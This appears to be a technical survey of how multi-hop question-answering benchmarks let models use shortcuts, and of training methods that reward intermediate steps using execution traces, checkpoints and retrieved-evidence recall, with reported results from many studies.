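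The test can still wrongly count a model's reasoning as disconnected. A model that learned in training when the Cold War started can answer correctly without the paragraph that gives the year, even if it connects the date to India's independence in the intended way. Success on the separate halves also doesn't prove that the model leaves the facts unconnected when it is given all of them.

### Making shortcuts less useful

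A model that relies on disconnected reasoning doesn't detect when one of the facts is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this to build a harder version of HotpotQA, in which each question appears with three different inputs. One contains all the supporting facts, and the other two each lack one of them. They also removed an irrelevant paragraph from the complete input so that a model can't identify it by its length. The model must classify each input as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. If it gets any of the three wrong, it scores zero for the question, so a model that always outputs "sufficient" scores zero overall.

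This lowered the answer score that XLNet could achieve by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. The combined score for answers and sentences that it could achieve this way fell to 36 with the new version, to 47 with an earlier method that adds misleading distractors, and to 33 with both. Some shortcuts remain, since a model can look for each fact separately and call the input sufficient if it finds something suitable for both.

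Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, changed the training instead of the questions. For a question q, they take one paragraph s and the remaining paragraphs c, and run the model F on three inputs:

- **F(q, s, c\*):** the real paragraph s, with paragraphs from other questions in place of c.
- **F(q, s\*, c):** a corrupted copy of s, in which random words replace some of the original ones, with the real c.
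- **F(q, s, c):** all the real paragraphs.

Training fits the following sum to the correct label, where C is a learned value that represents the model's guess without multi-hop reasoning:

F(q, s, c\*) + F(q, s\*, c) + F(q, s, c) − C

The first two terms are meant to capture what the model can work out from one part of the evidence, so that the third learns what requires both parts. The trained model uses only F(q, s, c) − C to answer questions, so answering takes no longer than before.

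Guo and colleagues tested this on four models. Each cell shows the F1 score before and after the change in training. A lower score is better in the columns for separate halves.

| Model | Answers | Answers, separate halves | Supporting sentences | Sentences, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 83.8 → 82.8 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 86.6 → 86.6 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
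| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 83.8 → 85.4 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 81.4 → 83.5 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

The method clearly helped BERT, an early Google language model, select sentences without relying on shortcuts, and it barely reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. The other results are less convincing. XLNet barely changed, DFGN relied more on shortcuts for its answers, and HGN relied on them less but answered less accurately.

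### Questions in which each step needs the last

The shortcuts exist partly because of how people write questions. A worker who sees two linked paragraphs can write a question that mentions both, but can't easily tell whether a model could guess the answer from only one of them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) therefore built the questions in *MuSiQue* by joining existing single-hop questions and testing each link.

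Two questions can form a chain if the answer to the first appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" To test the link, the researchers hide Nujoma's name in the second question and ask a trained model to answer it anyway. They also ask the model each question without any paragraphs, to catch answers that it has memorised. In principle, a chain passes if the model fails both tests:

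- M(qᵢ with the earlier answer hidden; C) ≠ aᵢ for every link
- M(qᵢ; no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ for every question

Here M is the model, C is the set of paragraphs, and aᵢ is the answer to question qᵢ. In practice, the researchers used thresholds for the overlap with the right answer and applied the second test only to questions that start a chain.

One HotpotQA question asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. A model is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut first, but the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so it can answer without finding out who wrote the book. The filter removes questions that can be guessed this way, and only 26.5% of the second questions in the candidate pairs passed it.

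Trivedi and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain why longer chains need this protection. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes k steps with probability pᵏ. If it can guess the last answer without the earlier ones, it succeeds with probability r, however long the chain is. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.75, working through two steps succeeds 81% of the time, more often than guessing, but working through three succeeds only 73% of the time. A model trained only on answers would then do better to learn the shortcut.

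Crowd workers turned the chains into 24,814 natural questions with two to four steps, at a total cost of about \$11,000, or roughly 44 cents each. Because the questions came from chains, the annotation includes every sub-question, its answer and its supporting paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and with 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset generated from templates. All scores are F1.

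| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by people | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Answers by a model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Answers from separate halves of the evidence | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Supporting paragraphs from separate halves | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
| Supporting paragraphs found without the question | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues had judged that about 6% of HotpotQA's harder questions needed only one paragraph, yet a model that read one paragraph scored 64.8. These findings are compatible because a model can pick the most likely answer from a paragraph that a person would say doesn't establish it.

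The last row of the table shows that a model could identify most of the supporting paragraphs in the two older datasets without reading the question, so those paragraphs evidently look different from the distractors. In MuSiQue, the distractors are supporting paragraphs for other questions, so a model can't tell the two apart by style. When Trivedi and colleagues took the distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, the model that didn't see the question scored 66.4 rather than 0.

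Overlap between training and test questions matters just as much. MuSiQue reuses single-hop questions in different chains, so a random split would let a model memorise parts of the test. With such a split, the model that reads one paragraph scored 85.1 instead of 32.0. In the published split, no sub-question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set appears in the test set.

A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one reasoning step, much like the transformed HotpotQA. A model has to identify which of the two is answerable. The model that reads one paragraph scores 2.3 on this version, while the best multi-hop model scores 34.8.

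Joining questions can introduce errors. *Omanic* (2026) describes a dataset with questions of up to four steps. Its reviewers check that each fact is still true in the combined question and that the wording doesn't reveal the answer. They look for errors such as an intermediate answer of 11 years that becomes 12 in the next step.

### Annotations that show how the facts connect

HotpotQA's list of marked sentences has no order and doesn't show how one fact leads to the next. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, argue that deciding separately whether each sentence belongs on the list can't test reasoning. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, adds the connection in the form of triples from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?", the triples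 are:

- (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl)
- (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl)

The 6th Earl ends the first triple and begins the second, so the chain is explicit. The rule that a father's father is a grandfather gives the answer. Software generated the 192,606 questions from templates and 28 such rules.

Joint F1 now combines the product of three precisions with the product of three recalls, for the answer, the sentences and the triples. A model that omits one of two triples but gets everything else right has a joint precision of 1 and a joint recall of 0.5, and scores 0.67. Ho and colleagues adapted the HotpotQA model to this task. It scored 43.9 for answers and 65.3 for sentences but only 14.9 for triples, so the sentence score alone would have made its reasoning look much better. Its joint F1 was 5.4. It often got one triple right, but it produced the whole set exactly for only about 1% of the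 questions.

Some of the gap comes from the notation. Graduate students averaged 92.6 for sentences and 75.6 for triples. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people and places with several names, only one of which counts as correct in the gold annotation. The generated annotation also contains errors. In 8 of the 100 examples they checked, the marked sentence didn't support the triple. One triple gives Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the marked sentence only mentions that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation.

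A model can answer questions without using the links marked in the annotation. A single-hop model solved about 80% of the questions, and Ho and colleagues kept those questions for training. The comparison with MuSiQue shows that even on the harder questions, models did well with separate halves of the evidence. Researchers can use triples to detect a missing connection in a model's explanation, but only the choice of questions and distractors can make that connection necessary for the answer.

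*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) introduces StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. The wording of "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" makes its steps clear, but the question about Aristotle doesn't mention dates. A solver has to realise that it needs to find out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, and then compare the two. The annotation breaks each question into such steps and pairs them with evidence from Wikipedia, much as a Fermi program attaches facts to sub-questions. Checking the steps is especially useful here because a guess at a yes-or-no answer is right about half the time.

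Entailment trees also record what follows from each combination of facts. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) presents 1,840 trees that three trained students wrote for school science questions. At each step, they wrote a conclusion that a reader would normally draw from the statements directly below it.

Thayaparan and colleagues reproduce a science question that shows why this helps. It asks for an example of a force producing heat, and the answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The explanation is a list of five facts, which could form a tree like this:

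1. A stick is an object, and rubbing means moving against, so two sticks rubbed together are objects moving against each other.
2. Friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other, so rubbing the sticks causes friction.
3. Friction is a force and raises an object's temperature, so the sticks getting warm is an example of a force producing heat.

This tree has three steps and eight statements, close to the averages of 3.2 and 7.6 that *METGEN* (2022) reports for the dataset. In the easiest task, a model receives only the relevant facts and has to build the tree. In harder ones, it also has to separate those facts from distractors or find them in a large collection.

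The more an annotation specifies, the more errors it can expose, but also the more often it may reject a sound alternative.

| Annotation | An error it can expose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked sentences | relying on an irrelevant paragraph | right sentences, but no connection between them |
| Linked triples | taking the 6th Earl's mother for his father | a different name for the same person counts as wrong |
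| Sub-questions with facts | leaving out the date of the laptop's invention | another way of splitting the question counts as wrong |
| Entailment tree | a conclusion that doesn't follow from its facts | another valid order of steps counts as wrong |

Developers can use any of these annotations to reward a model as well as to test it, but rewarding a model for naming the right sentences would also reward one that finds each sentence separately without combining them.

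### Shortcuts in large language models

The early tests used models that are tiny by current standards. Today's models do much better on HotpotQA, but this is hard to interpret because they have already learned much of Wikipedia in training. *GRASP* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini scores competitively on HotpotQA without being given any paragraphs, but does much worse on MuSiQue under the same conditions. A model that answers from memory can still name the right supporting sentences afterwards, so its citations may not reflect how it reached the answer.

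Models can also memorize shortcuts. A model that has often seen the first and last entities of a chain together may associate them directly and skip the entity in between. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once such shortcuts were removed.

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, had GPT-4o invent news events, people and organisations so that models couldn't rely on memorised facts. Each question comes with news articles and seven answer options, one of which is that the question can't be answered. Because the researchers know which article contains which fact, they can remove the evidence for one step of the reasoning and leave the rest.

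In one example, a model is asked what the author of an investigative piece known by the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about an ethical certification programme. One fact is that Selvia Renek wrote the piece, and another is that Renek doubted whether the programme was robust enough. Without the first fact, nothing connects Renek to the hashtag, so the model should answer that the question can't be answered. But it can still find someone who criticised the programme and assume that person is the author.

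When the connecting fact was missing, between 69.7% and 90.7% of the models' errors were the same answer they would have given if it had been there. An ordinary test supplies both facts, so that answer would count as correct, with no sign that the model needed only one of them.

Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the seven open-weight models tested, answered 79.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly when the evidence was complete. When part of the evidence was missing, the model detected this only 41.7% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step before answering lowered that rate to 36.8%. In a smaller sample, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% with complete evidence and 25.3% with incomplete evidence.

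Models can sometimes guess the answer even when the events are invented. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions without seeing any articles, compared with 25% expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaways in the questions, and suspect that a language model can recognise what another language model is likely to have written. Some of what looks like reliance on a single fact may therefore be reliance on the answer options.

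Training can make a model rely more on shortcuts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examines COCONUT, a method that trains a model to reason partly in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers added cues to HotpotQA's paragraphs that pointed to the right answer. After training on these paragraphs, the model was right almost 100% of the time when the cue pointed to the right answer, 13% of the time on the original questions, and almost never when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the cues was right slightly more than 60% of the time in all three cases. Real datasets don't contain such obvious cues, but the result shows that a model can come to depend on one almost completely if training rewards only the final answer.

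There is also evidence that newer models combine facts well when they have them. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports on five language models that answered questions from MuSiQue and NeoQA while reading 18 documents at a time. Accuracy fell to the level of the fact in the position that the model read least reliably. A model that needed only one of the facts would not have shown this pattern so clearly. Telling the models where to look raised accuracy by up to 11.49% when the facts were in bad positions, so part of the error came from overlooking facts rather than failing to connect them.

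Models trained to reason at length before answering largely overcame this problem. Even with many irrelevant documents in the input, they did as well as models that received only the relevant ones. HotpotQA's first model, by contrast, gained almost nine points when it read only the marked sentences. But the reasoning models had all the necessary facts in their input, so these results don't show whether they would notice a missing connecting fact, the case where the models in NeoQA did worst.

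## Rewards for single steps computed by running code

People had to mark the supporting facts in HotpotQA by hand, but an interpreter can label the steps of a calculation automatically. As it runs a program, it can record which lines ran and the value of each variable after each line. This record, the execution trace, gives developers the true result of every step as well as the final output.

### From a program to labelled steps

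Suppose a water company charges a school a fee of 200 dollars if the school uses more than 5,000 litres a day. A five-line program calculates the fee:

```
def fee(students, litres):
    daily = students * litres
    if daily > 5000:
        return 200
    return 0
```

Developers can turn it into step labels as follows:

1. Choose an input, such as 516 students who use 18 litres each.
2. Run the program and record the trace. Line 2 sets `daily` to 9,288, the condition on line 3 is true, and line 4 returns 200. Line 5 never runs.
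3. Use the trace to write questions about values and about the order in which lines run, or to set checkpoints where a model must state a value.
4. Have a model work through the program without running it, and compare its statements with the trace.

Here is a model that makes one mistake:

| Question | Trace | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What is `daily` after line 2? | 9,288 | 9,188 |
| Which line runs after line 3? | line 4 | line 4 |
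| What does the program return? | 200 | 200 |

Checking only the output would give this model full marks, because 9,188 is also above 5,000. For a school with 280 students, the same error of 100 litres would turn 5,040 into 4,940, which is below 5,000, so the model would also get the fee wrong.

### Traces rewritten as explanations

The simplest use of a trace is as a worked example for fine-tuning. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) ran Python programs for logic, maths and science problems with a debugging tool that logs every line. They used Qwen3-32B to rewrite each log as an explanation in ordinary language, then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B on about 15,000 of these explanations. They compared it with versions trained on other material from the same source, using average scores over seven tests of coding, maths and general reasoning.

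| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Problems with solution code | 47.2 |
| Raw traces | 36.4 |
| Explanations that Qwen3-32B wrote without traces | 56.9 |
| Explanations based on traces | 58.5 |

Raw traces greatly reduced performance. On one set of maths questions, the score fell from 59.5 to 3.1. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the format, which is very different from how a model normally reasons in words.

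Rewriting the traces solves that problem but introduces errors, so the resulting explanations are no longer correct by construction. When OpenAI's o3 checked 200 samples, it rated the intermediate steps as correct in 91.5% of the explanations based on traces and 73.0% of those written without them.

Checking only the final output doesn't remove errors in the intermediate steps. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) produced about 80 million explanations and discarded those that ended in the wrong output. One of their published examples passed because its output is right, even though it describes a stored value as growing by 1 at each step when the value stays at 1 throughout.

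A stricter filter compares the steps too. In *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built TracePile, a set of 2.6 million explanations. For algorithms, the model that wrote the explanations also had to list the intermediate values in a fixed format, and software rejected any list that differed from the real trace. For maths problems, the researchers checked only the final result.

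### Questions about values and the next line

Fine-tuning on explanations, even perfect ones, only teaches a model to imitate text. The training loss includes every token, so it may penalize writing 9,188 instead of 9,288 no more than choosing an unusual word. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for stating facts that an interpreter can confirm.

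The researchers had a model write programs that cover Python's built-in types and methods, with increasingly nested loops and conditions. They kept the programs whose output Qwen2.5-Coder-7B predicted correctly in at most three of ten attempts. Software then turned each program's execution trace into questions, 7.8 on average. When a variable changes, the question asks for its new value and type, and after a condition or loop, it asks which line runs next.

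The reward combines the output with the answers to these questions:

reward = 2 × [(1 − α) × output + α × steps]

Here *output* is 1 if the model predicts the right output and 0 if not, *steps* is the share of step questions it answers correctly, and α is 0.5. The model with the wrong value for `daily` answered one of the two questions correctly, so it would get 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.5. A model without errors would get 2.

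In half of the training examples, the model instead sees the output and has to find an input that produces it. Many inputs can be right. For example, at 18 litres per student, any school with at least 278 students would pay the fee. Tang and colleagues run the program on the model's input and accept it if the output matches. They don't ask step questions in these cases.

The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent. The average also includes three other tests.

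| Training | Predicts output | Finds input | States values | Names next line | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.8 |
| Output rewards | 74.9 | 76.5 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 71.4 |
| Explanations, then output rewards | 83.5 | 84.3 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 76.3 |
| Explanations, then output and step rewards | 85.6 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 80.8 |

With step rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model overtook a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which averaged 77.9. But nearly all of the 4.5 points that step rewards added came from stating values and naming the next line, the two skills that these rewards target directly. The other five scores rose by 0.5 points on average, and the score for finding inputs fell.

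Rewarding one type of question at a time had a similar effect. When rewarded only on next-line questions, the model scored 74.7 on those and 68.8 on value questions. When rewarded only on value questions, it scored 54.6 on next-line questions and 75.7 on value questions.

Step rewards had a modest benefit for writing code. Tang and colleagues trained the models further with rewards for programs that pass tests. The model that had received step rewards then averaged 57.1 on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for the model that had received only output rewards.

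### Values stated along the way

In *ExecVerify*, the questions are separate from the prediction of the output, but *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the values part of the solution. GPT-4o adds print statements after a program's important assignments and before the program returns a result, and an interpreter runs the program to get the true printout. The model being trained has to reason about each print statement, predict the value it prints, and then give the answer. The predicted values are worth one point in total, and the answer is worth another.

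One example is a program that changes the capitalisation of several strings and joins them. The model gets three of the six printed values wrong, including the joined string, but its final answer is correct. The response earns 1.48 points out of 2, whereas with an output reward it would have scored the same as a perfect solution. The answer contradicts the last value the model printed, so it evidently didn't come from the stated steps.

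Training compares each printed value with those in other attempts at the same program. It also gives a correct value extra credit if the values after it are correct. For print statement i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation + 0.3 × rᵢ × (1 + share of later values that are correct)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of step i. In the example with the strings, the first three values are correct and the last three are wrong. The factor multiplied by 0.3 is therefore 1 + 2/5 = 1.4 for the first value, 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 for the second, 1 for the third, and 0 for the rest.

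The formula is meant to favour steps that help later ones succeed, but it doesn't measure whether a step actually helped. That program processes the strings separately, so getting the first one right doesn't help with the second.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often the stated values and the final answers were correct. CodeReasoner, an earlier model, received rewards only for its final answers.

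| Model (7 billion parameters) | Stated values correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no further training | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeReasoner | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning and output rewards | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning and step rewards | 80.7% | 91.6% |

(Another of their tables gives 88.0% for the final answers of what seems to be the same model with output rewards, which would halve its gap to the model with step rewards.)

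All four models get more answers right than intermediate values, so some right answers must follow wrong steps. Step rewards made this less common, but about a fifth of the stated values were still wrong.

The advantage also depends on the model writing the values out. With the added print statements, the model with step rewards averaged 91.1% on CRUXEval, a test of predicting the outputs and inputs of short programs. Without them it scored 84.8%. Wang and colleagues take this second score as evidence that the model has internalised execution, but CodeReasoner scored 86.0% without any step rewards. With the print statements, the model uses about 50% more tokens than CodeReasoner.

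A developer could instead ask another language model to judge the steps. When Wang and colleagues tested this, GPT-4o judged 72.6% of the intermediate states correctly and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B judged 64.8%. They list execution at 100%, which is true by definition because the interpreter's record is used as the correct answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably judge better.

The 100% figure applies only to the printed values. Nothing checks the prose between them. Wang and colleagues also allow no print statements inside loops, because the traces would get too long, so an error that arises and cancels out within a loop goes unnoticed.

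### Predicting test results without running the code

A model that can simulate programs can also check its own code when running it would be slow or difficult. Maimon and colleagues trained models to do this for programming contests. Training on explanations based on execution traces raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting the outputs of short functions from 48.5% to 75.5%. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the predicted output, with +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. After this stage, the model that had learned from the explanations was still more accurate on contest programs, at 79.7% compared with 75.7% for the model that had not.

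In one example, the task is to decide whether someone can type a certain word by pressing Backspace in place of some letters. The model wrote a program that didn't account for Backspace doing nothing when the line is empty. It simulated the program on the sample test from the task description and predicted "NO" in all four cases, although two should have been "YES". It then found the mistake and fixed it.

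With this kind of self-checking, Meta's open-weight model CWM solved 63.2% of one set of contest problems. A version trained only to write solutions solved 60.8%, and the self-checking model solved 65.3% when given real test results instead of its own predictions. Simulating the code thus gave about half the improvement that running it did. Maimon and colleagues name large multiplications and logarithms as the simulation's main weakness.

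### Solutions that mix prose and tool calls

Many solutions combine explanations with calls to a calculator, a search engine or a scientific database. *ARCHER* (2026) trains small models on such solutions with separate rewards for the answer, calculator use, the validity of the sequence of steps, and agreement with worked examples. These rewards are meant to correct errors such as a wrong expression or a calculator result that the model does not use.

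Running a call can't confirm that it was the right one to make. If a question is about ethanol and the model looks up the mass of methanol, the software returns a correct mass for the wrong molecule. Steps written in prose contain no code to run. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels steps in two stages. It trains a process reward model on these labels, which cover 17,818 solutions to science questions.

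In the first stage, they run each call. A step counts as wrong if its code crashes or takes more than five minutes, or if its search returns nothing. In the second stage, a model continues the solution K times from each remaining step, and the step counts as correct if enough of the continuations reach the gold answer:

(continuations that reach the gold answer) / K ≥ γ

where γ is a threshold. A language model also judges whether the tool was suitable, whether the call had the right inputs, and whether the solution used the result properly.

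Sampling continuations can catch the methanol error, because solutions that build on the wrong mass usually end in a wrong answer. But this method measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Every competent continuation from `daily` = 9,188 would still reach a fee of 200, so the wrong value would pass unless the judge caught it.

A correct step can also fail because the rest of the problem is hard. If the model reaches the right answer from a correct step 30% of the time, and the rule requires two successes in four continuations, the step will get the wrong label about 65% of the time. Similarly, the first stage can fail a sound call because some scientific services take one to five minutes to respond, which can exceed the time limit.

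Measured against the labels, the trained reward model had an F1 of 0.83 for steps without tool calls but only 0.56 for steps with them. Just 48% of the tool steps it accepted were labeled "correct". GPT-5-Mini had almost the same F1 scores, 0.83 and 0.53. Because the test labels came from the same procedure, some of the disagreement may be due to wrong labels.

A developer can save time by predicting the quality of a call instead of running it. For questions about molecules and proteins, Zhao and colleagues found that a model that could run the code judged tool steps with 86% accuracy but took 283 seconds per case, mostly waiting for outside services. Their reward model took 0.76 seconds and was right 76% of the time, compared with 51% for the model it was based on when that model ran nothing.

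Despite its errors, the reward model was more useful for training than one that learned only from final answers. It raised scores from 40.2 to 54.6 on a test about biological molecules, from 65.2 to 68.9 on one in chemistry, and from 68.7 to 69.6 on one about laboratory protocols. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports better results from rewarding the written reasoning as well as the executed result. There, one model writes the reasoning and another, which stays unchanged, uses it to solve the problem.

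### Gains outside code

Tang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested their models only on reading and writing code. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of step rewards outside code. They had a model rewrite programming-contest problems as everyday stories with specific numbers. They then added checkpoints to the problems' accepted solutions and ran the code to get the true value at each one. The model being trained solves the story in words, and its reward is the share of checkpoints it reaches.

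The table compares maths scores from four of these studies. It shows the effect of training on explanations based on traces for the first three, and of replacing output rewards with checkpoint rewards for Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Maths test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | average of nine | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | average of nine | 77.6 | 78.8 |
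| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Maimon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Maimon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | average of four | 69.4 | 70.5 |

Only Llama improved much, and traces may not be the main reason. Nearly half of the examples in TracePile are maths problems, and the comparison is with a model that had no extra training. Qwen2.5-7B was already better at maths. Its average rose slightly, but would have fallen slightly without one test, the SAT. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, dropped from 50.9 to 44.8.

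Maimon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against broad transfer. Training on the explanations raised output prediction by 27 points but left maths scores almost unchanged. They ran the maths tests to check that the training did no harm, and it passed.

Zhang and colleagues found that checkpoint rewards also raised the average score on six general reasoning tests, from 63.8 with output rewards to 65.2. Most of that gain comes from one test, the science benchmark GPQA, and most of the gain in maths comes from AIME, where the difference is equivalent to one question in 30. Still, the checkpoint reward had higher averages in both maths and general reasoning than two process reward models trained on maths solutions, which did worse than the output reward.

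The stories improved results more than the checkpoints did. Training on the stories with output rewards had already raised the general average from 60.2 to 63.8. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, training on the stories with the same rewards raised it from 58.9 to 62.7, while training on the original contest problems lowered it to 56.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models recognise contest problems and try to recall code instead of working through the steps. In a separate test, a model started writing code for 38.7% of the original problems but only 0.7% of the stories.

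They also retrained a method they call ExecGrounded, which is apparently that of Jung and colleagues. It lowered Qwen3-4B's general average from 58.9 to 47.2, whereas Jung and colleagues had reported a gain of two points for the same model. The two groups used different tests and may have used different settings, but the results differ too much for the reported gain to be dependable.

Execution can also label reasoning steps for questions about images, as in *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026). Software computes each answer from the geometry of the pictured scene and records the intermediate results. The model receives only the image and learns to write out those results before it answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards only the answer and its format.

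### The right program for the question

Running a program can verify what it does, but not that it is the right program for the question. Suppose the water company applies its limit of 5,000 litres to each building, and the school has two buildings that each use 4,644 litres a day. The school then owes nothing, but the program still returns 200, and a model that traced it perfectly would earn the full reward for every step and for the wrong fee.

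This gap doesn't arise in *ExecVerify* and *StepCodeReasoner*, because their questions are about the program itself, but it does arise when the question is about something else. Jung and colleagues started from existing programs and used problem descriptions that a language model had written to fit them. Zhang and colleagues started from accepted contest solutions, but a model rewrote the problems. If a description omits a condition that the code depends on, every checkpoint is a correct value for a different problem. A spurious program has the same flaw, even though its trace is as accurate as a correct program's.

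Evidence that a program fits its question has to come from outside the program, for example from people who know what the output should be. Contest problems include a few sample tests for this purpose, and CWM checked its solutions against them. After CWM corrected its solutions, 82.5% passed the sample tests, but only 63.2% passed the larger set of hidden tests, which also cover unusual inputs and speed.

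## Rewards for finding and using the right evidence

Many questions depend on facts that a model has to look up, and a program interpreter can't check whether the model looked up the right ones. A model trained for this writes a search query, reads the passages returned, and then searches again or answers. Developers can reward the searches if they know which facts the answer depends on, or can estimate how much each fact helps.

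### Good searches that earn nothing

Search-R1, the standard recipe for training such models, rewards only final answers that exactly match the gold answer. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S3-R1* that a model can therefore make three perfect searches, fail to combine the results, and get zero reward. If other attempts at the same question succeed, training then makes every step of the failed attempt less likely, including the good searches.

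Most of these systems compare each reward with the average for the same question, so if every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, suspected that this would hurt small models most, because they seldom get an answer exactly right. They trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters using three kinds of answer reward. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results for all three random seeds, even when they measured performance by exact matches. Partial credit for overlapping words did better.

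Giving partial credit for the answer still doesn't separate good searches from bad ones. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a model can answer correctly after redundant searches if it already remembers the answer.

### Paying for gold documents

Goel and colleagues average the answer score with the share of gold documents that the model retrieved in any of its searches:

R = (exact match + recall) / 2

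Take the MuSiQue question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" One gold document identifies the first president as Sam Nujoma, and another names Hifikepunye Pohamba as Nujoma's successor. Four attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Gold documents found | Answer | Answer-only reward | Reward with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both and combines them | 2 of 2 | Pohamba | 1 | 1 |
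| Finds both but confuses the two men | 2 of 2 | Nujoma | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finds only the first | 1 of 2 | Nujoma | 0 | 0.25 |
| Finds neither and answers from memory | 0 of 2 | Pohamba | 1 | 0.5 |

The two failed attempts now get different rewards, so training can favour the better searches even if no attempt succeeds. An attempt that finds all the evidence but misreads it also gets the same reward as one that finds none but answers correctly from memory.

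Goel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue and compared it with the same model trained with the Search-R1 recipe. The table gives averages over eight attempts, in percent. CofCA is a set of multi-hop questions about counterfactual texts.

| Test | Exact matches, Search-R1 | Exact matches, recall reward | Documents found, Search-R1 | Documents found, recall reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 31.7 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
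| HotpotQA | 29.8 | 44.1 | 56.3 | 72.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.8 | 47.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| CofCA | 18.4 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 46.4 |

The recall reward may not account for all of these large gains. The same training run also changed settings that limit how far each update can move the model, and the Search-R1 run was prone to collapse without them. Adding questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the documents behind hard MuSiQue questions raised the scores again, to 34.5% on MuSiQue and 48.3% on HotpotQA.

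On MuSiQue, the new model seems to have become more consistent at finding documents rather than able to find new ones. In the best of eight attempts, both models found 69.9% of the gold documents.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of rewarding evidence. They generated 14,000 questions by joining relations from Wikidata, so they knew every sub-question and the passages that answer it. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions with different rewards. One rewarded coverage, the share of sub-questions whose supporting passages the model had retrieved.

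They also varied which part of an attempt got the credit. Adding a quarter of the coverage score to the reward for the whole attempt raised the average F1 on seven question sets from 51.25 to 52.64. Crediting only the words of the search query that found the evidence raised it to 54.34. On multi-hop questions alone, this second method scored 4.81 points higher than answer-only training.

On questions with annotated evidence, the model trained with this reward retrieved more of the supporting passages than the model with answer-only training. But when Huang and colleagues compared cases where both models had retrieved the same share of those passages, the two answered about equally well. The reward evidently taught the model to find more evidence but didn't improve how it used that evidence.

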